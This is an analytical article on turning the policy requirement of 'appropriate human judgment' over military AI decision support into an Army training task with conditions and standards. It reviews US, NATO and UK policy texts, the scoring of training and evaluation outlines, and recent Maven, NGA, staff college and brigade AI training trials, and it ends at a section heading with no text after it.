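# Writing "appropriate human judgment" as a military training task with conditions and standards

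## What the policies ask of people and what they leave undefined

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets, forecast supply needs and draft plans, and several have adopted policies on the part that people must keep in the resulting decisions. The key phrase in United States policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment". These armed forces also have an established way of training people, which starts from a task. A task is a defined, observable activity, with a start and an end, that a person or unit performs. Its conditions are the circumstances, equipment, information and time limits under which they perform it. Its standard is the stated level of performance that counts as success. So when a policy requires an officer to exercise appropriate judgment, the officer's trainer needs to know what actions to look for.

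Suppose an intelligence officer in a brigade headquarters is using AI decision support, meaning a system that uses AI to produce material for a decision that a person then makes. The software adds a building to the list of proposed targets. This entry is a recommendation, a term that covers any AI output offered for a decision, including estimates and courses of action as well as targets. The officer agrees within four seconds. She may have known the building from that morning's imagery, or she may have stopped looking after the first thirty correct entries. The second case would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. The two cases look identical from across the room, and the wording of the policies gives a trainer no way to tell them apart.

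### Who has to do the judging

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes its requirement that the design of these weapons leave room for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this is a requirement for the weapon, the duty falls on the people who design and approve it. An engineer can go a long way toward meeting it with a display that shows the target and a control that stops the attack, but this doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the display. A unit could have fully compliant equipment and nobody who has ever practiced the judgment that the equipment allows.

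A separate sentence in the directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. But it uses the word "care" instead of "judgment", and most of its content comes from the rules it cites.

The Defense Department's 2020 AI ethical principles come closer to what a trainer needs. Under the principle headed "Responsible", personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI. That sentence has a person for its subject and an active verb, but it doesn't describe anything an observer could watch for.

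NATO's 2021 principles use nearly the same words, but with "AI applications" as the subject and no human actor. The British equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, which puts ethical principles from 2022 into practice. Those principles require clear human responsibility for AI systems, defined means of human control, and an appropriate understanding of the systems among the people concerned. An organization could meet much of the responsibility requirement by listing the names of the people responsible. Australia issued its own defense AI policy in March 2026.

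| Text | Subject of the sentence | What the sentence requires | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, design clause | Weapon systems | A design that leaves room for appropriate human judgment over force | Weapons |
| US Directive 3000.09, care clause | People who authorize, direct or operate the weapons | Appropriate care, and compliance with law and rules | Weapons |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Personnel | Appropriate judgment and care | All military AI, in combat and outside it |
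| NATO principles, 2021 | AI applications | Development and use with appropriate judgment and care | All AI in alliance defense |
| UK principles behind JSP 936 | Human responsibility | A clear allocation, with defined means of control | All AI in UK defense |

### Weapons and staff tools

The difference in scope matters because the officer with the target list isn't operating a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists what the directive excludes, including cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On an ordinary reading, software that ranks buildings or drafts a course of action is not a weapon system, so its users fall under the 2020 principles alone.

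That boundary is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander, and finds it unclear where such agents fall under the Pentagon's definitions. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets "selected by a human operator". If the operator selects a target by accepting a recommendation with one click, the human choice that puts the weapon in this milder category takes place inside a tool that the directive doesn't cover, and the quality of that choice depends on how the operator handles recommendations.

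Weapons within the directive's scope are also tested against adversaries who adapt, and many need senior officials' approval both before development and before fielding. Staff tools have had less of this scrutiny so far, so a lot depends on the user for now. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the performance, testing and ethical compliance of the AI models that the department uses. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028.

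### What the directive orders on training

Directive 3000.09 requires that adequate training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures be available, that the department review them periodically, and that operators and commanders use them "to understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy". The Congressional Research Service presents this as a way to help people decide whether using a weapon would be careful and lawful. The directive also assumes that operators have been trained, since it requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators".

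The operative verb in the order is "understand". A trainer can test understanding in a written exam by asking in what weather the sensor fails, what the confidence score measures, and which kinds of vehicle the software confuses. An officer who can't answer these questions is unlikely to judge the output well, but one who answers them all may, after thirty recommendations, still accept the next one without looking. The order covers what people should know about the machine, but not what they should do with a particular output. The word "adequate" is also as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

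### The 2027 defense bill and the rewrite of the directive

Both Congress and the White House moved to change these texts in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18-9 on June 10 for its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law, and reported it to the full Senate on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, a phrase that appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026).

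The clause about personnel comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the committee's text largely follows. If the bill became law, the requirement for weapons would apply to people. The bill also sorts "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, though this does not supply the missing definition. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure to act as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if that risk would be moderate to high. Other AI capabilities are at Level 2 if they use legally protected personal data, or if their failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the mission.

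These levels describe hazard, and the bill does not specify anything a person must do at Level 2 but could skip at Level 1. A trainer could use the levels to decide which tools need the hardest exercises, but not to decide who passed. It is also unclear where staff tools belong. A planning tool whose failure would wreck an operation seems to belong at Level 2, but the bill excepts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which might well include a planning tool.

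A less prominent clause would be more useful to trainers. Before the department fields a system, a senior official would have to verify that interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. A record of how trained people handled good and bad recommendations under known conditions would be suitable evidence. The committee's draft would also help because, according to Liang, it requires systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, which an evaluator could compare with what the officer did. However, the bill makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring adequate training, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

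The House committee's version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and Basumallik and colleagues quote its requirement for procedures to "identify the human commanders or operators responsible" for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. This requirement is modest, but an evaluator can check it by asking three people at a headquarters who has the authority to stop the system and seeing whether they give the same name.

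None of this was law in early December 2026. The House voted down the rule for debating its own version and made that defeat final on July 13. In the Senate, LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recorded a motion on July 27 to take up the bill. On December 8 a new House text followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a text negotiated by both chambers. No section heading in its title on research and testing mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09. That is weak evidence about whether the Senate clause survived, since the previous year's provisions on AI and on waivers of the directive were in other titles.

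The directive itself is under revision through a separate process. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations, but this requirement doesn't describe how they should act. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that congressional Democrats were concerned the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. The 90 days ended on September 3, apparently without the public release of a new text. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, but that notice doesn't make the change public. The January 2023 wording is therefore the one to work from, though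 it may be replaced.

### Why "appropriate" has no fixed level

The United States has defended the vagueness of "appropriate human judgment" as a deliberate choice. A government white paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, domains and types of warfare, operations, and functions of the same weapon. Just Security traces the position to an American statement at the United Nations in 2016 and notes that the phrase still has no formal or agreed definition.

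The argument for flexibility is sound but incomplete. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to decide, while a staff choosing tomorrow's targets has all night. Requiring two independent sources for every recommendation would be fatal on the ship, but a rule loose enough for the ship would allow the staff to do almost anything.

Flexibility extends to who exercises the judgment and when. In the American sense, human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and those decisions may come well before anything fires. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.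 A trainer who watches only the drone operator at that point could miss the judgment that mattered most. It may have been made by the commander, who approved the target and could have set a limit on how old the sighting was allowed to get.

So commanders and trainers are left to define most of what "appropriate" means, with some guidance. Just Security describes the appropriate level as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the system might fail. A training task states nearly all of these factors under its conditions. This suggests that "appropriate" is too flexible for one standard to cover all circumstances, but that a standard could still be set for particular ones. If the task specified the tool, its known weaknesses, a limit of twenty minutes and two other sources the officer can consult, an experienced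 person could probably write down what a competent officer would do.

The policies leave open who that experienced person should be and why that person's version of "appropriate" should bind anyone else. Two divisions could cite the 2020 principles in support of different standards for the same tool and the same twenty minutes, and neither could use the principles to show that the other was wrong.

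## How a training and evaluation outline works

In the US Army, the school or staff responsible for a subject, called its proponent, defines what competent performance of a task looks like. The proponent for infantry, for example, is the Maneuver Center of Excellence. The proponent publishes a training and evaluation outline ("outline" for short), which sets out the task's conditions, standard, steps and scoring. Every unit of the right type trains against the same outline, so the standard for a rifle company's attack is the same in every division. Anyone who wanted the Army to train "appropriate human judgment" as a task would have to write it in this form.

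The rules for outlines come from the U.S. Army's field manual *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), which replaced a 2016 edition, and nothing seems to have replaced it since. In April 2024 the Army reissued ADP 7-0, the doctrine publication that the manual expands on, and the new text matches the manual, according to the Army's *ADP 7-0 Training now available*. In August 2025 the Army added Training Circular 7-0.4, which explains an outline component by component, according to its *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025). In January 2026 the Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026) still presented the training circulars as expansions of FM 7-0.

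### Title, conditions and standard

An evaluator, the trained observer who records performance, first sees a number and a title on an outline. The Army National Guard's *Company Training Management* (2024), a pamphlet for company commanders, explains the example 07-CO-1092, "Conduct an Attack – Rifle Company (IBCT)". The 07 stands for the infantry proponent, CO for a company, 1092 for the task and IBCT for an infantry brigade combat team. Companies in brigades with Stryker vehicles or tanks have separate attack tasks, and the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) notes that an outline is the wrong document for soldiers from another type of unit or echelon. A policy on AI can refer to "personnel" in general, but whoever writes an outline has to decide whether the task belongs to one intelligence officer, a staff section or a whole brigade headquarters, and then write a separate outline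 for each.

The conditions come next. The Army's outline 71-CO-5100, *Conduct Troop Leading Procedures* (2018), is a good example here because the task is almost entirely thinking and communicating. Troop leading procedures are the eight steps by which a small-unit leader turns an order into a plan. Larger headquarters, which have staffs, use the longer military decision-making process. Under the outline's conditions, the company has an order from above with its maps and boundaries, a full set of people and equipment, working communications and its own written procedures. The enemy is a "hybrid threat", a mix of regular and irregular forces, and the setting is "dynamic and simple". The company should also do some runs in full chemical protective gear. Local commanders may make the conditions harder as the unit improves.

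The standard comes next, and in this outline it has two parts. The first is a description of how the company should plan, making the most of the available time and following doctrine, established timelines, the commander's intent, higher orders and its own procedures. On its own, this description would help a trainer little more than the Pentagon's directive does, because "the commander's intent" is no easier to observe than "appropriate care". The second part sets numerical thresholds. For the top rating, 85% of the company's leaders and 80% of its soldiers must be present, and the company must succeed on 90% of all performance measures, 100% of the critical ones and 90% of those reserved for leaders. These figures date from 2018, when the Army used a five-step scale that it has since dropped.

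### The evaluation criteria matrix

Most of those numbers reappear in a table called the evaluation criteria matrix, which gives a proficiency rating based on the training conditions and the share of measures passed. A collective task, one that a unit performs together, now has three possible ratings, which FM 7-0 defines in words. A trained unit (T) performs the task without significant shortcomings. A practiced unit (P) has basic proficiency but may need significant further training, and an untrained unit (U) can't perform the task.

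The matrix covers the operational environment, including the enemy, and the training environment, which can be live, virtual or constructive (a computer simulation in which simulated people operate simulated equipment). It also covers attendance by leaders and soldiers, and whether the unit has had an external evaluation in the past 12 months. The commander two levels up orders an external evaluation, and leaders from outside the unit's chain of command conduct it.

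The matrix limits the rating a unit can earn in easy training. Under the 2018 outline, a company that did everything right in an easy exercise could not receive either of the top two ratings, which required it to perform under the full conditions and in front of external evaluators. A headquarters that accepts forty correct recommendations in a row has shown very little about its judgment, so a trainer writing an outline for judgment could use the matrix to withhold a T until the staff has also faced some incorrect ones.

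### Steps, marks and the arithmetic

The body of the outline lists numbered performance steps, and the evaluator marks each one GO, NO GO or N/A. Evaluators score a sub-step only if the proponent has marked it with a plus sign, meaning it is critical, or an asterisk, meaning leaders must perform it. Many sub-steps have neither symbol and serve as guidance on what the numbered step involves.

According to the Army National Guard, a unit needs a GO on 100% of the critical sub-steps and at least 80% of the leader sub-steps to earn a T. The proponent sets the other cut-offs in each outline's matrix, including the overall share of GOs and the boundary between P and U. The 80% threshold looks more lenient than the 90% used in 2018, but the older figure was for the highest of five ratings, and T is now the highest of three.

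Suppose an outline has five critical sub-steps and ten separate leader sub-steps:

| Headquarters | Critical GOs (of 5) | Leader GOs (of 10) | Total GOs | Meets both minimums for a T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 13 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 7 | 12 | No, 70% of leader sub-steps |
| C | 4 | 10 | 14 | No, one critical sub-step missed |

Headquarters C has the most GOs but still can't be rated T. The plus sign, which marks critical sub-steps, therefore defines the standard more than any percentage does, and deciding where to place it is the most consequential judgment in the document. If checking a recommendation against independent evidence were an ordinary sub-step, a staff could skip it every time and still be rated T, but if it were a critical sub-step, a single omission would rule out a T.

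When the list is short, a percentage threshold can also leave no room for a mistake. The scoring table for troop leading procedures has only eight lines, one for each step of the method. Seven GOs out of eight is 87.5%, so under the 90% rule of 2018 a company had to pass all eight.

The N/A mark may inflate scores, because evaluators use it for steps they did not witness as well as for steps that do not apply. The summary block at the end of the outline lists the number of measures evaluated and the number marked GO, so a step that nobody saw presumably does not count toward the score. A company with six GOs and two NO GOs scores 75%, but it would score 100% if the evaluator missed the two failed steps. The risk is modest for an attack, where people notice whether a platoon moved, but much larger for the intelligence officer with the four-second approval, whose checking an evaluator could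 easily miss.

The summary block also has columns for several attempts, and the Army National Guard tells evaluators to enter the result of the last one in the matrix. First sergeants, the senior enlisted leaders of companies, are supposed to make sure that soldiers train "to standard, not time", and repeat a task until they meet the standard. This works well for skills that improve with practice. But when the task tests whether a staff notices a false recommendation, a staff that has just learned which one was false can pass the second attempt from memory, so that attempt would need new material.

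GO and NO GO don't show how well a step was done. An officer who checks two good sources and one who glances at a single poor source may both get a GO for "checks". *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)* (Foo, 2019), from the Army's research institute, studied how people use outlines and which scoring method they prefer for steps and sub-steps. The current format still allows only GO or NO GO, so any finer distinction has to go into the wording of the step.

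### The evaluator's record and the commander's assessment

Army doctrine separates evaluation from assessment. Evaluation is the observation of performance against standards, and it produces the marked outline. Assessment is the verdict on the unit, which only the commander may give. The U.S. Army's fact sheet calls the evaluator's own T, P or U an "opinion" on how well the unit did, even though it is calculated. Two trained evaluators could mark the same step differently, and this problem becomes serious with an outline for AI.

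Commanders start with the marked outline and add what they have observed themselves and heard from subordinate leaders and senior commanders. FM 7-0 instructs them to give outlines the most weight but not to rely on them alone. It illustrates this with an invented company commander, Captain Angela Hawkins, whose company was rated P for occupying an assembly area. After a field exercise, she reads the outlines that evaluators from a neighboring company filled in, listens to her platoon leaders, considers what she saw herself and raises the rating to T.

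According to the Army National Guard, a commander who disagrees with the evaluator's rating may raise it one level after discussing it with the next higher commander, or lower it without any discussion. The commander circles and initials the chosen rating on the outline, so a later reader can see both ratings.

There is a good case for having the commander make the final assessment. One exercise is a small sample, and a commander who has watched a staff for a year knows things that an evaluator can't learn in two days. But the case is weaker when the task is judgment over AI output in a headquarters. Many of the recommendations go to the commander for approval, so the commander is one of the people being observed. A brigade commander who approved a bad course of action could still assess how well the headquarters handles such errors. External evaluators and the conversation with the higher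 commander reduce this problem, but the commander still makes the final assessment.

### From a unit's mission to one person's task

Units don't have time to train everything, so the Army ranks tasks by their connection to the mission. Mission-essential tasks rank highest. These are the collective tasks a unit trains on to be proficient in what the Army designed or assigned it to do, and Army headquarters approves a standard list of them for each type of unit. Below company level, the most important collective tasks are called battle tasks. Individual tasks rank below those, and FM 7-0 describes them as clearly defined and measurable activities that one person accomplishes. Individual tasks also have outlines, with a title, conditions, steps and measures, but the T, P and U ratings are for collective tasks.

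Leaders connect the levels through a "task crosswalk". In the manual's example, a company commander picks a movement to contact, in which a company advances to find the enemy. A platoon leader selects an attack as one of the supporting battle tasks, a squad leader selects support by fire, and the squad's individual tasks then include moving under direct fire and adjusting artillery. Units do this work because, as the Army National Guard notes, proponents currently don't. According to the pamphlet, leaders may choose from 343 individual infantry tasks for support by fire alone, in addition to 71 common soldier tasks and 55 battle drills. The pamphlet advises them to favor tasks that support several larger ones. In a headquarters, checking an AI recommendation would be a strong candidate because it would support targeting, intelligence and supply.

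However, linking a supporting task to a mission-essential task in the crosswalk doesn't make its rating count toward the mission-essential task's rating. The U.S. Army's *clarifying mission essential and supporting collective tasks* instructs leaders to rate a mission-essential task from its own outline "without consideration of" the supporting collective tasks. By the same logic, if a brigade's intelligence officer failed an individual task on checking recommendations, the brigade's rating would not change unless its own outline included a line on checking them. A commander can add tasks for an assigned mission, but the unit's overall training level, which goes into readiness reports, comes from the standard list alone. The brigade could therefore fail a free-standing task called "exercise appropriate judgment over AI" without any effect on its reported training level. Adding one critical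 sub-step to the outline of an existing mission-essential task would probably change more behavior.

### How much discretion the format already allows

The outline for troop leading procedures suggests that a system of GO and NO GO marks has room for judgment and for words like "appropriate". Some of its content is mechanical, though. Leaders are to use one-third of the available time for their own planning and leave two-thirds to subordinates. If the mission is twelve hours away, the order should be out after four, which an evaluator can check with only a watch.

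The outline has leaders choose a plan by developing one or more courses of action, playing each one through against the enemy's most probable response and comparing the results. It lists eight factors for the decision, including the time available, the risks, the results of reconnaissance and casualties. The last is "professional judgment". The outline doesn't define the term or indicate how much weight it should have against the other seven.

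The proponent marked developing courses of action as a critical sub-step but gave choosing among them neither a plus sign nor an asterisk. The scoring table puts everything from the study of the terrain to the final choice on a single line, "Made a tentative plan". The Army thus acknowledges that the choice takes judgment but doesn't score it separately.

The proponent did mark several actions around the decision as critical. The leader must brief the higher commander to confirm that both understand the mission the same way. The company must then send out reconnaissance to verify the weaknesses it found when it played the plan through, and its leaders must build the results into the final version. An observer can watch all of this without knowing whether the plan is good. The reconnaissance step is close to what a trainer would want from someone using AI decision support, because it checks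 a product of planning against evidence from outside the planning room. It is a precedent for scoring whether people make the check without prescribing what they conclude, although a company can carry out every check and still pick a poor plan.

According to the U.S. Army's fact sheet, an outline also doesn't specify how a unit accomplishes a step, and leaders often have to consult doctrine, unit procedures and their own experience to decide whether it was successful. For reconnaissance, the 2018 outline lists maps, imagery, aircraft, specialist units and a visit by the leaders themselves, without ranking them. This is sensible, because the right source depends on the weather, the enemy and the time left. But it also means that a common outline standardizes less than it seems to. Two divisions with the same line about checking a recommendation could have quite different local procedures for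 what counts as a check.

Some tasks are even looser. FM 7-0 gives the example of a staff task called "Perform Duties as a Member of a Battalion Staff," which covers most of a staff officer's daily work. Battle drills are at the other extreme, because soldiers process information, decide and act without deliberate decision-making. The manual includes a staff exercising its command post as one of these drills. The Army therefore already trains groups to make both fast and slow decisions, and an outline on AI recommendations could take either form, depending on whether the staff has minutes or a whole night to decide.

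The format doesn't guarantee careful drafting, though. The 2018 outline has sixteen numbered steps for an eight-step method because it gives every step twice in slightly different words, and the symbols marking critical items don't match. One version of the warning order, the early notice that a leader sends to subordinates, marks four items as critical, including the mission and the time and place of the full order. The version directly below it marks none. Whether a leader who forgets to mention the time has missed a critical sub-step therefore depends on which version the evaluator reads. If this can happen with a procedure that the Army has taught for decades, an outline on a new subject will need a trial run before anyone relies on its ratings.

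### Marine, joint and British formats

Other forces use the same basic elements, with a few differences that matter for judgment. The US Marine Corps publishes training and readiness manuals in which each task, or "event", has a condition, a standard and a sustainment interval, which is the number of months after which Marines must perform it again. Regular repetition suits tasks that involve judging AI recommendations, because people who rarely see a bad recommendation are likely to stop looking for one. A fixed interval would work less well if the software changed a week after the test.

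For headquarters that combine several services, a standard in the Universal Joint Task List consists of a measure, such as hours taken or percentage achieved, and a criterion, which is the acceptable value. This allows a standard such as catching nine out of ten false recommendations, which an Army author would have to rewrite as a line scored GO or NO GO. But the commander chooses the criterion to suit the mission, so one headquarters may require nine out of ten and another seven.

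British training analysts also describe a job in terms of performance, conditions and standards, then list the knowledge, skills and attitudes that each part requires. An Army outline has no component for attitudes. A British author could list skepticism of machine outputs presented with high confidence as an attitude an officer should have, but would still need to identify something the officer does that an evaluator could see.

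## What armed forces now teach and test about AI tools

No armed force appears to have published a task, an outline or a qualification that tests how well people judge AI output. Several forces teach people to operate AI tools, and a few of their courses cover rejecting the tools' output. But as of early December 2026, no public description of these courses includes a standard for rejecting it, such as a line an evaluator could mark GO or NO GO after watching someone handle a bad recommendation.

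The public record has large gaps, so it can't firmly establish that no finished standard for checking AI output exists. The Army Training Network, where proponents post training material, is a secure website with more than 1,200 pages, according to the U.S. Army's *Updated proponent training material on ATN* (2026). The Marine Corps keeps its training materials for the Maven Smart System, a major American AI tool, on another secure site, and the Army's Maven course for senior leaders is classified. An outline on checking AI output could be in any of these places. Still, officers who have planned with AI tools are publicly asking for training in how to check them, and in August 2026 an Army official described the service's Maven classes as still under construction. These statements make it less likely that a finished standard exists outside public view, although the evidence is indirect.

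### Maven courses

Palantir developed Maven, a software platform that the US government owns. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and it flags possible targets. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

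In March 2026, the Army described its plan for training on Maven, a command-and-control system (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The official in charge said, "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible". The Mission Command Center of Excellence at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, would develop a standardized, hands-on, eight-hour course for soldiers who operate the system. The Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, would add Maven to its core curriculum so that graduates would know the system their next unit uses. A data academy would offer further courses. The Army would then merge these efforts into a single System Training Plan as it made Maven an official system of record.

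By June the operator course was down to six hours. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) lists it alongside a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a 40-hour course for "builders" and a manual with 70 tutorial videos. Instructors took the operator and builder courses to a support group in Puerto Rico, where the operator course focused on mapping and on layering data in one of Maven's applications. According to the same account, Maven has cut the time needed for tactical decisions "from hours to seconds".

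Operating Maven, such as layering data on a map, is a different skill from questioning its output. To question a flagged target, a soldier has to find out what report or image it rests on, how old that evidence is, and whether anything outside the system supports it. The Army's public accounts describe the first skill in some detail but say little about the second. Instructors may well cover it during the six hours, since a public affairs article doesn't list everything a course teaches. But there is no public sign that a soldier could fail the course for accepting a bad flag.

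The first publicly known formal Maven qualification is for building tools in the system. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes a five-day pilot of the builder course, held in May, in which instructors from 11 Army training complexes learned to bring data into Maven and turn it into applications. Graduates of a later advanced course will receive an Additional Skill Identifier, a code that marks a special qualification on a soldier's record. Building may help judgment indirectly, because someone who has connected a data feed knows some of the ways it can break, but the people who receive the finished product haven't had that experience. One student in the pilot leads a team that writes operations orders and wants to use Maven to automate that work. The staffs reading those orders would need to know how to check them.

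Later reports describe more users but no test. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) quotes the Army official Paul Reese as saying in August that the service was moving some Maven systems to the staff college and "rapidly trying to build classes" for soldiers and leaders. Reese expected everyone to get part of the Army's new command software within about 30 months. The Marine Corps had about 5,500 Maven users in the month before an August training summit, and since October all of its commands have been able to get accounts. Terrill reports that the Marines will publish an implementation plan separately. Neither that plan nor the Army's single training plan seems to be public.

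### Completion records and a pledge

The Marine Corps also requires every Marine, active and reserve, to complete a general AI course by December 31, 2026. The order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), describes a one-time online course of about 45 minutes that emphasizes "awareness rather than technical expertise". Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) adds that the course covers responsible use and has interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy and operational uses.

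A Marine's training record will show course completion, but the goal in the order is harder to record. The course is meant to give Marines "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation" with AI tools, so that they work faster. This motivation is an attitude, like those in British training analysis, and it mostly favors using the tools more. "Risk-informed" leaves room for doubt about an output, but a completion record doesn't show whether a Marine has any. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in fiscal year 2027 and might go further.

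The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery and manages AI development for Maven, has come closer to a qualification. In 2024 it began teaching a responsible AI course, with one version for developers and another for users. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, the course ends with a three-round scenario in which students join a red team, a group that looks for faults, and deal with concerns about a model. Each round has a plot twist. The agency required the course for one directorate, made it optional for everyone else, and planned to make it an official certification.

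That scenario is probably the closest public example of an exercise in questioning AI. But the agency hasn't published what a student must do to pass it, and reviewing a troubled model as part of a team is different from deciding whether to accept one building on a target list. NGA says everyone taking the certification will be asked to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Mark Munsell, a senior official there, compared the training with the agency's long-standing work qualifying people to derive precise coordinates for guided weapons. An examiner can check those coordinates against the true position, but there is nothing similar to measure in a signed pledge.

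### The staff college wargame

The Command and General Staff College has taught human override of AI outputs explicitly but briefly. On November 12, 2025, two groups of 16 officers used an AI agent to wargame their plans for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. In this kind of wargame, a staff plays through its plan turn by turn. The AI agent adjudicated, deciding what happened when the two sides met. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that students and faculty first received two hours of instruction on an overview of AI use, writing prompts and human override of outputs.

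Two instructors and four students describe the event in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. In each turn, staff sections entered their units' tasks and locations in a table, and an operator submitted these to the agent, which returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, supplies and intelligence. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds, asked the agent for clarifications, corrected what they thought was wrong and moved on. Reading even 800 words in 90 seconds means reading more than 500 words a minute, so the officers must have read the output before the huddle, divided it up or skimmed it. The whole turn took 15 to 25 minutes, which was enough time for any of these.

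The officers overrode the agent by raising the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvoes, and by stopping it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. They also compared its results with tables of missile effectiveness. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

The college mainly measured output. The officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. The officers also identified 40% more risks and possible branches of the plan. The article reports a fivefold gain in turns, but it also gives nine as the total for the officers' two groups combined. If each group ran its own game, they averaged four and a half turns each, a little more than twice as many as a group that finished two by hand. Senior observers judged the plans comparable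 to those of experienced headquarters.

Nobody seems to have scored the overrides for accuracy. The article states that officers used judgment "more often and at higher fidelity" than in manual wargames, but it doesn't give the number of faulty outputs, the share that officers caught, or the number of sound outputs that they made worse. When officers raised the enemy's lethality, they may have corrected a faulty output or made a sound one worse, depending on whether the original figure was too low. No group used the agent without the two-hour block of instruction, so the effect of that instruction is unknown. Most of the people who reported the success had also helped to build the agent.

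The article recommends that every field-grade officer learn "rapid validation and override of AI outputs, including hallucination detection" (a hallucination is false output presented as fact). This is close to a task title, but a task also needs conditions and a standard. The exercise could have supplied some of the conditions, including the 90-second huddle and the missile tables.

### Three brigade orders in about 23 hours each

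A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried AI in a more demanding setting, a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. For one order, the lead planner described the operation aloud at a map for about twenty minutes while software transcribed the description. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's format.

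The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, prepare drafts for mission analysis, build timelines, and generate awkward questions for a planning meeting. It kept AI out of developing courses of action, authorizing fires, accepting risk and signing orders. The trial therefore mostly tested how officers check drafts and provides little evidence on how they handle a recommendation about what to attack.

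The captains list serious errors in the drafts: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. They warn that any of these could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a linkup. The section chiefs caught the errors, which the captains attribute to "training and discipline, not luck".

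That may be right, but their account can't establish it, because they give no count of errors and an error that everyone missed would not be on the list. To count misses, exercise designers would have to plant known faults in the AI output (seeded errors) and see which ones the staff found. The 23 hours was measured, but without a comparison group. The captains base their view that most brigades are slower on their knowledge of other rotations.

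They also note that their tools worked in a connected, unclassified setting, and advise brigades to rehearse planning without AI. They want each type of product to have a named validator and Army schools to teach output validation as core material. They think FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, will eventually need a chapter on staff work with AI. The U.S. Army notes in presenting its circular on outlines that proponents base them on doctrine. Proponents now have little doctrine on AI to draw on, which helps explain why there is no published outline.

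Other academic work has not yet filled the gap. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, suggest ways for instructors to use AI without letting students hand over their thinking to it, but don't propose a test. Pfaff (2026) proposes measures of how well a whole system of people, data and machines fits its environment. These might help a commander assess a headquarters, but they set no passing level for an individual officer using an AI tool.

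### What Britain requires of user training

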